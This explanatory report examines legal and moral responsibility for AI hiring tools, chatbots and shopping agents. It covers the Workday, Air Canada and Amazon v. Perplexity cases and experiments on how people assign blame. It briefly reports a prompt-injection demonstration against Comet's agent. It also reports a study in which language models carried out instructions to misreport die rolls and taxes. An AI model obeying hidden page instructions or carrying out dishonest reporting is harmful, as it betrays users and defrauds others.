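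The test is sensible, but it may help Workday in March. Recruiters at one company might follow the scores closely while those at another barely look at them, so Workday could be an agent for the first company but only a vendor to the second. Workday is now arguing that a court can judge agency only job by job. Lin took a different approach in 2025, holding that whether the AI disadvantages older applicants is a common question, however much weight each employer gives the AI's recommendations.

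In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. A few months earlier, the Supreme Court had held that judges need not defer to such agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. Chang argues that neither change matters much to the Mobley ruling, because Congress left "agent" undefined and courts give an undefined legal term its common-law meaning. California has gone further, and since October 2025 its regulations have defined an employer's agent to include anyone who exercises a traditional employer function on the employer's behalf, including through an automated decision system.

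### A database, a knockout filter and a ranking model

Suppose a hospital receives 400 applications for a payroll job, including one from a well-qualified woman of 58, and plans to interview ten people.

The recruiter searches a database for "payroll," gets 90 results in alphabetical order and reads them. The vendor has no part in choosing among the candidates, so Lin and Chang would treat the vendor as the seller of a tool. If the recruiter skips everyone who graduated before 1995, the hospital alone is responsible. The answer could change if the database sorts results by its own measure of relevance and the recruiter reads only the first page.

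Suppose a hospital uses a knockout filter that rejects every applicant who answers "no" when asked if she can work on site. The filter might reject an applicant at 2 a.m. without anyone at the hospital seeing her name. Its decision is final and affects someone outside the hospital, but the hospital wrote the rule. Under Lin's 2025 order, the filter's vendor is in the same position as a company that makes spreadsheet software.

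Chang's test works less well for the knockout filter. Under the test, a vendor is an agent when its algorithm keeps rejected applicants from reaching a human, and very fast rejections are a sign of this. The knockout filter rejects applicants very fast and keeps them from reaching a human. Decisional weight therefore needs a second condition, that the vendor's software supplied some of the judgment.

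A ranking model compares all 400 applications with the job posting and places the woman 212th. The recruiter opens the top 30. She has no real chance of an interview, even though the software has not rejected anyone. The hospital did not choose the ranking criteria. Lin and Chang would both have good grounds to call the vendor an agent.

If the recruiter instead reads all 400 and uses the ranking only to break ties, Chang would probably say the vendor is not an agent. The woman could still belong to the group Lin defined in 2025, because the AI scored her, did not recommend her and reported the result to the employer. She might have trouble proving that the score harmed her.

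A vendor held liable as an agent would not necessarily bear the full cost. Chang points out that staffing agencies have operated under this kind of liability for decades, and that vendors and employers can shift the cost between them by contract. A small employer may have to accept a large vendor's terms, but the applicant would at least have two companies to sue.

### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt* involved only one company. On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that a customer who had already traveled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's date. But the words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page that said the airline would not consider requests made after travel.

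Moffatt bought tickets there and back and applied for the reduction on November 17. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words," but the airline did not pay the refund. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that handles claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*.

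In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot." Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission." Rivers found that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

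Rivers used the phrase "separate legal entity" to interpret Air Canada's argument, which the airline had not explained. Calling the chatbot an agent would not have helped the airline. The argument would have been weak even if a human employee had given the answer, because a business is generally liable for what its staff carelessly tell customers in the course of their work.

Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, its chatbot's answer was misleading, and it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result. Air Canada said the correct rule was on another page, but Rivers saw no reason a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot or check one against the other.

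An employee had told Moffatt that the bereavement fare was about $380 each way. Rivers compared that fare, plus taxes and fees, with what Moffatt had paid and awarded $650.88 in damages. (The individual amounts in the decision come to $670.88, so two addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt $20.) With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02.

The decision is a weak precedent because it comes from a small-claims tribunal and Air Canada barely defended itself, producing neither the contract terms it relied on nor an explanation of how its chatbot worked. But the reasoning does not depend on the technology. Rivers did not need to ask how tailored the answer was or whether the chatbot had exercised judgment, because the airline had put the chatbot on its own website to answer customers. The same approach would make an airline liable for a chatbot it rented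 from another company, even without a finding that the supplier was its agent. Mobley needs the agent theory because he is suing Workday, the software's supplier.

Moffatt also had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Job applicants usually cannot see the scores employers receive, so the applicants suing Workday need records from Workday or the employers to prove that Workday's AI scored them at all.

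## Shopping agents and the user's authority: Amazon v. Perplexity

Workday's software and Air Canada's chatbot worked for businesses. A shopping agent acts for a customer, using her store account to pick a product and paying with her card. The store may refuse to deal with the program, and the customer may not want what it bought. Amazon raised the store's objection in court in November 2025. The customer's objection depends mostly on contract law and a model statute from 1999.

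### How Comet buys something

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with a built-in agent called the Assistant. A user signs in to Amazon in Comet as she would in any browser, then tells the Assistant what to buy. Perplexity says Comet stores her login details on her own computer, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* describes the next steps, based on Perplexity's appeal brief. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page or copies its code, then sends an encrypted version to Perplexity's servers. The servers reply with an instruction, such as searching for a product or clicking a listing. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the user's browser, captures the new page and sends that too. By repeating these steps, it can open several listings, compare them, put one in the cart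 and check out with the address and card on file.

Perplexity's servers determine where to click, but the clicks happen on the user's computer. Amazon receives requests only from that computer. Amazon's own expert conceded that there were "no direct requests from Perplexity hosts to Amazon.com."

### Amazon's objections

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to have the Assistant send a label that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

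In a cease-and-desist letter of October 31, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering customers the option to add a product to an existing delivery. It also objected that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon sued four days later, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. It also sued under California's equivalent law.

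The security concern is real. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, a rival browser company, showed that instructions hidden in a web page could make Comet's agent act against its user. But Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. It earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, and Perplexity told the court that "AI agents don't have eyeballs" to see the ads. An agent that ignores sponsored listings might serve a shopper better than Amazon's search results, as long as nobody pays the agent's provider to steer her elsewhere.

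Perplexity responded that the Assistant acts with the authority of the user, who may access her own account with any software she chooses. The company compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout.

### *Facebook v. Power Ventures*

The main precedent against Perplexity was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a website where people could see their contacts from several social networks on one page. In December 2008 it offered $100 to the first 100 people who each brought in 100 friends. Participants let Power create promotional events and messages through their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's IP address, but Power continued from other addresses.

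The court held that Power could at first have reasonably believed that its users' permission was enough, but that after the letter it also needed Facebook's permission. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box, then is banned from the bank for bringing a shotgun. The key does not entitle him to come back, because he needs permission from both the friend, who controls the box, and the bank, which controls the building.

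By this comparison, a user's permission may fail once a site objects because, although she can share her account, the site owns the computers that hold it. The court added that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough by itself to violate the CFAA, so Facebook's letter and block mattered a great deal. Amazon had also sent a letter and put up a barrier.

### The rulings of 2026

On March 9, 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney followed *Power Ventures* and granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts while a case is pending. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon." She ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and to destroy its copies of Amazon's data. Two Ninth Circuit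 judges suspended the order about a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

On August 4 a three-judge panel set the injunction aside. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* reprints the main passages. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the panel held that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." That left the question of whether Perplexity had used this tool to enter Amazon's computers, and the judges thought it probably had not. In their view, the user enters with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity does not enter merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make users criminally liable for helping Perplexity break in.

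The panel did not overrule *Power Ventures*. According to *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026), the panel observed that the 2016 court had "assumed without discussion" that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had mostly considered whether that access was authorized. If Perplexity never accessed Amazon's computers, it did not need Amazon's permission. The California claim failed for the same reason.

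Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the trial court, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. The new complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). No court has yet made a final decision on whether Perplexity broke any law.

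### Where the software runs, and whom it serves

The August ruling depends heavily on where Comet runs. ChatGPT's agent uses a virtual computer belonging to OpenAI, so OpenAI's machines contact the store directly. Even if a customer gave both agents the same order and got the same product, it would be easier to describe OpenAI than Perplexity as the one accessing the store's computers. The panel left open whether a company with more control over its agent could be the one gaining access. If it were, *Power Ventures* would apply and the user's permission might not be enough.

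Wu thinks the rule should depend on whom the agent is acting for rather than where the server is located. Courts would presume that a provider shares its user's right to access the site, unless the site showed that the provider had used the visit for its own purposes. This follows the agency-law principle that authority extends only as far as its purpose. It would also keep a version of *Power Ventures*, because Power was using its customers' accounts to advertise itself. Wu's test is harder to apply when a purchase benefits both the customer and the provider, as when a seller pays the provider a commission.

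The ruling also leaves users exposed to enforcement by Amazon. According to a footnote in the opinion, Amazon can still regulate access through "private terms of service for its users." Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, quotes the footnote in his comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), a guest post on his blog. Techdirt points out that if users are the ones accessing a site, companies know whom to pursue. Amazon's terms already let it close the accounts of customers who use forbidden agents on its site, though Wu found no sign in the record that it had closed the account of anyone using the Assistant.

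In September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Shoppers saw a notice that an unauthorized agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed." An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon runs its own agent, "Buy for Me," which shops on other retailers' sites.

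### Does the purchase bind the user?

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), in force in every American state except New York, answers part of this question. Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records independently, without an individual's review. Under section 14, an electronic agent can form a contract with a person or with another electronic agent. Two electronic agents can do so even if nobody knew what the agents were doing or read the terms.

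According to the official comments, a contract can form without a human decision because the necessary intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine." The person who employs a tool is generally responsible for its results because the tool "has no independent volition of its own." Despite its name, an electronic agent is therefore treated as a tool that binds the customer as her pen would, and the rules on authority that limit a human agent's power do not apply.

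The drafters knew their definition might become outdated. In their comments, they predicted that AI could let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically," and invited courts to interpret the definition accordingly. The statute also does not settle whose tool a particular program is. The federal law on electronic signatures accepts a contract made by an electronic agent only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound." A seller could cite the Perplexity ruling to argue that the Assistant is the customer's tool, but the panel limited its holding to access under the hacking laws.

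In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting for national legislatures to enact. It lets the parties to a contract agree on who is responsible for a system's actions. If they have not agreed, it attributes an action to the person who uses the system to carry it out, and that attribution does not change solely because the result is surprising.

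The Model Law also has a limited exception that UETA lacks. The other party may not rely on a system's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. This resembles the protection that agency law gives to people who deal with an agent in good faith, since a seller can still rely on an odd order if it had no reason to suspect that the user didn't expect it.

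### A pair of running shoes

Suppose a customer tells her agent to buy running shoes in her size for under $120. The agent buys a nonreturnable pair for $118, and the seller pays the agent's provider a 10 percent commission, or $11.80. A similar pair was available for $109 with free returns. The shoes the agent bought arrive and pinch her toes.

The seller will almost certainly keep its $118. The agent stayed within the customer's price limit, and she said nothing about returns. A human assistant who did the same might have exceeded the implied authority she gave, since people who buy shoes without trying them on usually want the option to return them. Even then, apparent authority would protect the seller, because it saw an ordinary order from her account, with her card. The result is the same if the agent is treated as her tool.

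Whether she has a claim against anyone else depends on why the agent chose those shoes. It might have made a mistake, such as reading "final sale" as a discount. UETA's section 10 wouldn't help her then, because it covers only errors that a person makes herself when dealing with another party's program, and only if the program gave her no chance to correct them. Under the general law of mistake, she would usually have to show that the seller had reason to know about the error or that enforcing the sale would be unconscionable, and a routine order for $118 is evidence of neither.

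Singapore's highest court faced a larger error of this kind in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs swapped one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that the other side must have known the price was a mistake. The majority upheld the trades. Because the programs followed fixed rules, the judges looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the programs, and he had not been trying to exploit such an error. That approach works badly for a language model, because no programmer writes the rule it uses to pick a pair of shoes.

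The case is different when an agent exceeds its authority. If the agent paid $139, it broke an explicit instruction, and a human agent would have had no actual authority to spend that much. A human agent might have to pay the extra $19 herself, like the assistant who overspent on the courier. The seller could still hold the customer to the sale because it did not know about the customer's limit, and under the Model Law it could rely on the order for the same reason.

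Her bank may not help either. Federal law caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized use at $50, but a use counts as unauthorized only if the person making it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. She gave the agent access to her card and received the shoes. She could try to recover the $19 from the provider for ignoring her instruction, if its terms of service allow such a claim.

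If the agent read the listings correctly but chose the $118 pair because of the commission, the explanation would be divided loyalty. She would see nothing wrong with the order. A human agent who secretly took the commission would have breached the duty of loyalty, and the customer could generally claim the $11.80 even if the shoes were worth the price. The provider does not automatically owe her that duty, though scholars have proposed that it should.

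Consumer law fills part of the gap if the provider misled her. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission finalized a $350,000 settlement with LendEDU, a loan-comparison website, over allegations that it sold places in rankings it called objective. A provider that promises its users the best deal while favoring sellers who pay would run a similar risk. But only the commission can enforce the federal law behind that settlement. The customer would have to use a state consumer statute and usually prove a loss, which might be the $9 difference in price and the lost chance to return the shoes. Few people would sue over that, or even learn that they could.

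European Union law gives her a simpler remedy against the seller. A consumer who buys most kinds of goods online from a business can withdraw within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, although she may have to pay the return postage. She could usually return ordinary shoes for a refund whether the agent had misread the listing, overspent or chosen them for the commission. Nobody would need to examine the software, though the provider could still steer her next purchase.

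### Signed payment mandates

Better records could prevent some of these disputes. In September 2025 Google, with more than 60 payment and technology companies, announced the Agent Payments Protocol, a common format for purchases by AI agents. It uses "mandates," digital statements of what a customer has authorized, which she signs with a secret key stored, for example, on her phone. Others can check the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed the text.

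If she is present for the purchase, the agent finds the shoes and the seller signs an offer listing the exact item, price and terms. She reviews it and signs a "cart mandate." A separate "payment mandate" shows the card network and her bank that an AI agent took part. She approved this pair at $118, which leaves little room to dispute the agent's authority. The agent works like the cautious version of a tool, recommending a purchase for her to decide on.

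If she wants the agent to buy while she is asleep, she signs an "intent mandate" in advance. The version Google published in 2025 contains a description of what she wants and an expiry time. It can also name permitted sellers or products and require that the item be refundable. The agent may then buy an item that meets her conditions without asking her again.

A mandate can change the legal result as well as the evidence. An ordinary seller does not know about a customer's private $120 limit, just as the singers in the Edison case did not know about the agent's private instructions. But a seller that has received a mandate with a signed limit of $120 can't reasonably believe that the agent may pay $139. The customer would have a good argument that the agent lacked even apparent authority and, under the Model Law, that the seller should have known she did not expect the purchase.

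The $118 pair is a harder case. If she had ticked the box for refundable items, the purchase would break the mandate. But the 2025 format does not require refundability by default, so a customer who never thought about returns would have signed a document that permits the sale. The agent also writes the description of her request that she confirms. If it changes "shoes for running on trails" to "running shoes" and she doesn't notice, her signature makes the error look like her choice.

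Even an accurate mandate leaves most of the judgment to the software. Hundreds of pairs might cost less than $120 and be refundable, so the agent still has to weigh cushioning, reviews and price. A signature can prove that she allowed any of them, but it can't show that the agent chose one because its seller paid the provider $11.80.

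## How people assign responsibility for AI advice and delegated tasks

A customer may have to pay for shoes that her AI agent chose badly, even if she did nothing wrong. Owing the money does not make her morally responsible for the choice. A person is morally responsible for an outcome when others can fairly praise or blame them for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share: the person had some causal influence on the outcome, could have known what their action might lead to, and was free to act differently.

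Someone who follows a chatbot's advice usually influences the outcome, because she carries out the advice, and acts freely, because she could refuse. It is often harder to tell whether she could have known what would happen.

### Computers as surrogate agents

Johnson and Powers (2009), in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, compare computers to surrogate agents, people such as stockbrokers, lawyers and performers' managers who act for others. A stockbroker pursues her client's interests within the limits of her role, and her own interest is in doing the job properly. A program has no interests of its own, but a user similarly runs it to get an outcome she wants, gives it information and expects it to stay within limits.

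A client can sue a broker whose work falls below a standard of diligence. Johnson and Powers suggest that people should develop such standards for computer agents too, perhaps before the agents come into use. They also stress that a surrogate needs accurate information about the client, which a human surrogate often has a duty to gather and update. By that standard, a chatbot that recommends a dose without asking what else the patient takes has done poor work, even if the dose would suit most people.

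The comparison works less well when a program serves someone other than the person who relies on it, as a shopping agent may if its provider earns commissions from sellers.

A program can be a surrogate without being a moral agent in the full sense. Johnson argues in *Computer systems* (2006) that an action starts with an agent's mental states, including an intention to act. These cause an outward event that affects someone who can be helped or harmed. A computer's internal states also cause outward events that help or harm people, but a computer has no intentions that arise from freedom. She concludes that the designer, the program and the user all deserve moral evaluation because each contributes to what happens. On this view, people can judge a program to be harmful or badly designed without blaming it.

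### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame. The maker of an ordinary device specifies what it will do, which gives the user control over it. If a user burns down her house while using a candle in the normal way, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

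Matthias then imagines an office elevator that learns from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The manufacturer also could not have promised an error-free elevator, because it learns by trial and error. Matthias holds that people are responsible only for what they can control, and concludes that nobody is responsible for the delay.

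One reply is that someone chose to install the elevator. Johnson writes that computer systems will remain products of human decisions no matter how independently they behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar idea from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who give the example of a drunk driver who may be unable to control the car when he crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink too much. Similarly, a company that releases a chatbot cannot predict every answer, but it can foresee that sick people will ask about their medication.

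Matthias anticipated part of this reply. He accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevator without a proper warning, but treated that as separate from responsibility for the executive's delay. He also thought there might be no safer product to choose. In one of his examples, a program diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, and society accepts some errors for the sake of the benefits.

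Matthias is right to separate the two, but the responsibility gap is narrower than his examples suggest. People can fairly blame a company for taking an unreasonable risk even if it did not foresee the exact result. The gap remains when a company tested its product properly and warned users honestly, but a rare error still hurt someone. Such cases existed before learning machines, as Matthias's example of a remote-controlled Mars vehicle shows. If the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, while radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody blames the technician. Society bears the loss, though the law can make someone pay for an accident without finding them at fault.

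### When tailoring shifts responsibility

Judges in several American states have used software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a 2016 analysis of 7,000 defendants' scores, which found that the scores predicted reoffending poorly and seemed racially biased. The judges did not fully understand how the software calculated the scores, partly because the algorithm was proprietary.

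A printed list of a defendant's convictions is completely tailored to him, but the judge decides what each conviction means, so she is responsible for the sentence. A software-generated score adds the developers' judgment about how much each fact should count. If the formula is public, the judge can object that it gives too much weight to an offense he committed at 17, and she is nearly as responsible as she would be with the list. If the formula is secret, she can't make that objection, so some of the responsibility for an unjust sentence belongs to the developers and the officials who adopted the software.

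The judge keeps some of the responsibility because she knows she cannot see the formula, and she could give the score less weight. Christiana Pillot was in a weaker position when a website chose her bankruptcy exemptions, because she did not know what an exemption was. Being unable to inspect a tool's judgment therefore reduces a user's responsibility most when she does not know there is anything to check or has no reasonable alternative to relying on it.

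Tailoring alone takes little responsibility away from the user, but it can add to the provider's, because the total amount of responsibility is not fixed. Someone who writes a printed guide to epilepsy drugs cannot know which readers are about to stop taking them. A company whose chatbot has a user's diagnosis, dose and symptoms can design it to recognize when that user is in danger, so people can reasonably expect more of the company.

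### Drivers and their warning systems

People do not always assign responsibility this way. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge a driver at a junction with bad visibility, where a car with the right of way is approaching. Each participant read one version of the story. The driver's AI assistant was on or off, it communicated by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and the driver either crashed or avoided crashing. Participants rated the responsibility of the driver and the assistant separately, on scales from −100 to 100.

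After a crash, participants rated the driver's responsibility 28 points lower when the assistant was on than when it was off, and the assistant's 47 points higher. They still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant. When the driver avoided the crash, having the assistant on lowered the driver's rating by 43 points and raised the assistant's by 137, which left the two about equal. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no detectable difference.

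A follow-up study with 194 people used the crash story but replaced the AI with a warning system without AI. Turning this plain system on did not significantly change the responsibility rating of either the driver or the system. But the driver's average rating still fell by 17 points, not far from the 28-point fall with the AI, so the evidence that only AI relieves drivers of responsibility is fairly weak. The difference between the devices' own ratings is much clearer, since the AI's rose by 47 points when it was on, while the plain system's fell by 14.

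Participants in both studies described the device as a tool, but some also held the AI responsible. Longin and colleagues suggest that people attribute some intention to an AI, enough to give it a degree of control over what happens. On that explanation, people can call the AI a tool because of its job in the car and still hold it responsible because they believe something intelligent contributed, just as an employer can use an assistant as a means to an end and still give her credit. Participants may instead have meant only that the AI helped cause the outcome, as people say that ice was responsible for a crash, and their ratings of causal influence followed the same pattern. However, this reading does not easily explain why the plain system gained no responsibility, since a plain warning also influences a driver.

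Participants could rate only the driver and the assistant, so anyone who blamed the manufacturer could express this only by blaming the AI. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants could also judge other parties connected with an automated system, and held all of them responsible to a similar degree. They considered a supervisor more responsible when the system was supervised, and the other parties more responsible when it was fully autonomous.

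The driving experiment used short written stories about a single situation, and its comparison of AI with a plain instrument relies on results from two separate studies. The experiment tested whether involving AI mattered, not whether tailoring did, so it cannot show whether people would blame an assistant more for advice fitted to one driver.

### Delegating a die roll

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines what people ask machines to do for them. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents, while falsely reporting ten sixes paid 60.

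The researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the die rolls themselves or to delegate the reports to a program in one of three ways. Some wrote rules that told the program what to report for each number. Others trained it by choosing a set of example reports that was honest, sometimes inflated or all sixes. The rest set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit."

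About 95 percent of people who reported for themselves were honest. Among those who delegated the reporting, the share fell to about 75 percent with rules, 50 percent with examples and 15 percent with the dial. In another study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were almost the same.

Köbis and colleagues explain this by how uncomfortable people feel about cheating. Someone who writes a rule to report a 3 as a 6 has to spell out the lie, but someone who turns a dial toward profit doesn't. The drop in honesty from 95 to 75 percent among people who wrote rules surprised the researchers, because a rule offers little deniability. Handing over the task may itself make people less careful about honesty.

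The dial probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have been honest about 14 percent of the time, close to the 15 percent observed. But people writing rules had even more ways to cheat, and most of them stayed honest. The main findings also held when the researchers measured the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. So vagueness seems to encourage cheating, although the 15 percent figure is a poor measure of how much.

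In a further study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and AI agents. They reported that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and they did not ask for significantly more cheating from the AI agents than from the human ones. But the human and AI agents responded very differently. When instructed to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time, and Llama 3.3 79 percent.

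The researchers also ran a tax experiment in which participants had to declare their earnings and pay 35 percent to the Red Cross. The AI models carried out about 60 percent of the requests to declare nothing. Across the two experiments, human agents carried out about 25 to 40 percent of requests to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money.

General reminders about honesty often failed to stop the models from misreporting die rolls. The most effective safeguard was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions that specifically prohibited the misreporting. This is hard to apply widely because someone has to anticipate each kind of cheating and write a rule against it.

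The participants were American and the stakes were only a few cents. Companies have since replaced the models, so the compliance rates may not apply to current ones. The researchers did not measure blame. They inferred the moral burden from people's choices, and their questions about moral emotions gave no clear result. The task involved almost no tailoring, so people can use a machine to avoid stating a lie even when it has no information about them.

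### Personalization, trust and reliance

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) came close to isolating the effect of personalization. The researchers asked 240 American investors to rank three anonymized drug-company stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it fitted its arguments to details such as their age, job, income and values. Separately, for half of all participants, it matched its style to their personality. The recommendation and the evidence stayed the same.

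Matching the style had no reliable effect on the rankings. Fitting the arguments to the person increased the share of participants who changed their ranking, from 35.0 to 59.2 percent, and moved the rankings toward the AI's. Participants who received fitted arguments said the AI had influenced them more, but their ratings of its correctness, intelligence and trustworthiness were not detectably higher. Several rankings were defensible, so the study measured the AI's influence without showing whether it led to bad decisions. Participants also made no real investments.

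A longer study, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller effect. In it, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Depending on the group, the chatbot had either no personal information, summaries of the person's earlier conversations, or a profile based on a survey. At the end, participants considered the AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. People with a personalized chatbot did not accept more of the impossible suggestions than people without one.

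After the first day, people with personalized chatbots were less willing to take advice than people whose chatbots were not personalized. Personal information cannot fully explain this, because the chatbot that used past conversations had no past conversations to use yet. Its instructions to personalize may have caused the difference. The two studies may have had different results because the investment AI argued for a fixed position, while the relationship chatbot let users guide the conversation.

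Akbulut and colleagues also describe a 2025 trial by Kirk and colleagues in which personalization made people see an AI more as a friend than as a tool. This trial is the most direct evidence that tailoring changes how people classify an AI. However, people can think of a chatbot as a friend without holding it responsible for its advice.

Personalization can also reduce trust. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) found that people trusted an agent less when it personalized its work without regard to their privacy preferences than when it did not personalize. The effect was smaller when the agent's autonomy depended on the risk involved.

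Tailored explanations can help users think for themselves. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested an assistant that gave reasons for its answer to users who trusted it little, and reasons for a different answer to users who trusted it a lot. Over-reliance fell from 56.4 to 42.4 percent among the trusting users, and under-reliance fell from 65.1 to 44.4 percent among the distrustful users. Simply adding reasons may do less. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), a pension experiment with 400 people, giving a rationale had no detectable effect on how closely participants followed the AI's recommendation.

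None of these studies is known to have measured blame. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) suggests that people still held a human adviser responsible when an AI assisted, but bases this on trust ratings. No known experiment varies only personalization and asks people whom they blame. Researchers could adapt the stock experiment by telling participants that the stock the AI favored had lost half its value, then asking how responsible the investor, the AI and its provider were.

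### Whom people should blame

Even a perfect experiment of that kind could not show whether people blame the right party. In the driving study, participants rated the working AI 86 points more responsible when the driver avoided the crash than when the driver crashed, although the difference depended on what the driver did. A fair judgment of the AI would depend on how good its warning was.

People can also make the opposite mistake and blame the nearest human, such as a pilot, for what a system does even though she barely controls it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone," according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A hospital could put a doctor in that position by having her approve hundreds of AI recommendations a day, with no time to read the reasons for them.

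Users can also be inconsistent about their own part. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) points out that someone who takes an AI's advice can say both "I only used a tool" and "it was my decision." Both can be true, and neither determines how much blame she deserves. A participant who set the dial to maximum profit knew that the program could earn her more only by misreporting, so she was as responsible as someone who wrote a false rule. But if a taxpayer asks an AI for an accurate return and it hides income in a way she could not reasonably have noticed, she is mostly blameless, and the company that released the AI is more responsible than she is.

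The investors who heard personalized arguments fall between these cases. They had the same evidence as everyone else and were free to keep their rankings, so they remained responsible for their choices. But a provider that used such arguments to sell a particular stock would be responsible for steering its users, and more so if it hid its interest in the sale.

Blaming the AI can let people off too easily. Johnson objects that treating computers as independent moral agents hides their connection to the people who design and use them. If people had blamed only Matthias's elevator for the missed meeting, nobody would have asked why the building's owner had installed it without a way to call it manually.

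## Proposals for assigning liability when AI agents act

A person or company has to bear the cost of a bad result from an AI agent, even if people blame the agent. To decide who pays, lawmakers and scholars have proposed treating the AI as a product, judging its conduct by the standards for a human agent, giving it legal duties, dividing liability by who controlled each step, or requiring its provider to be loyal to the user.

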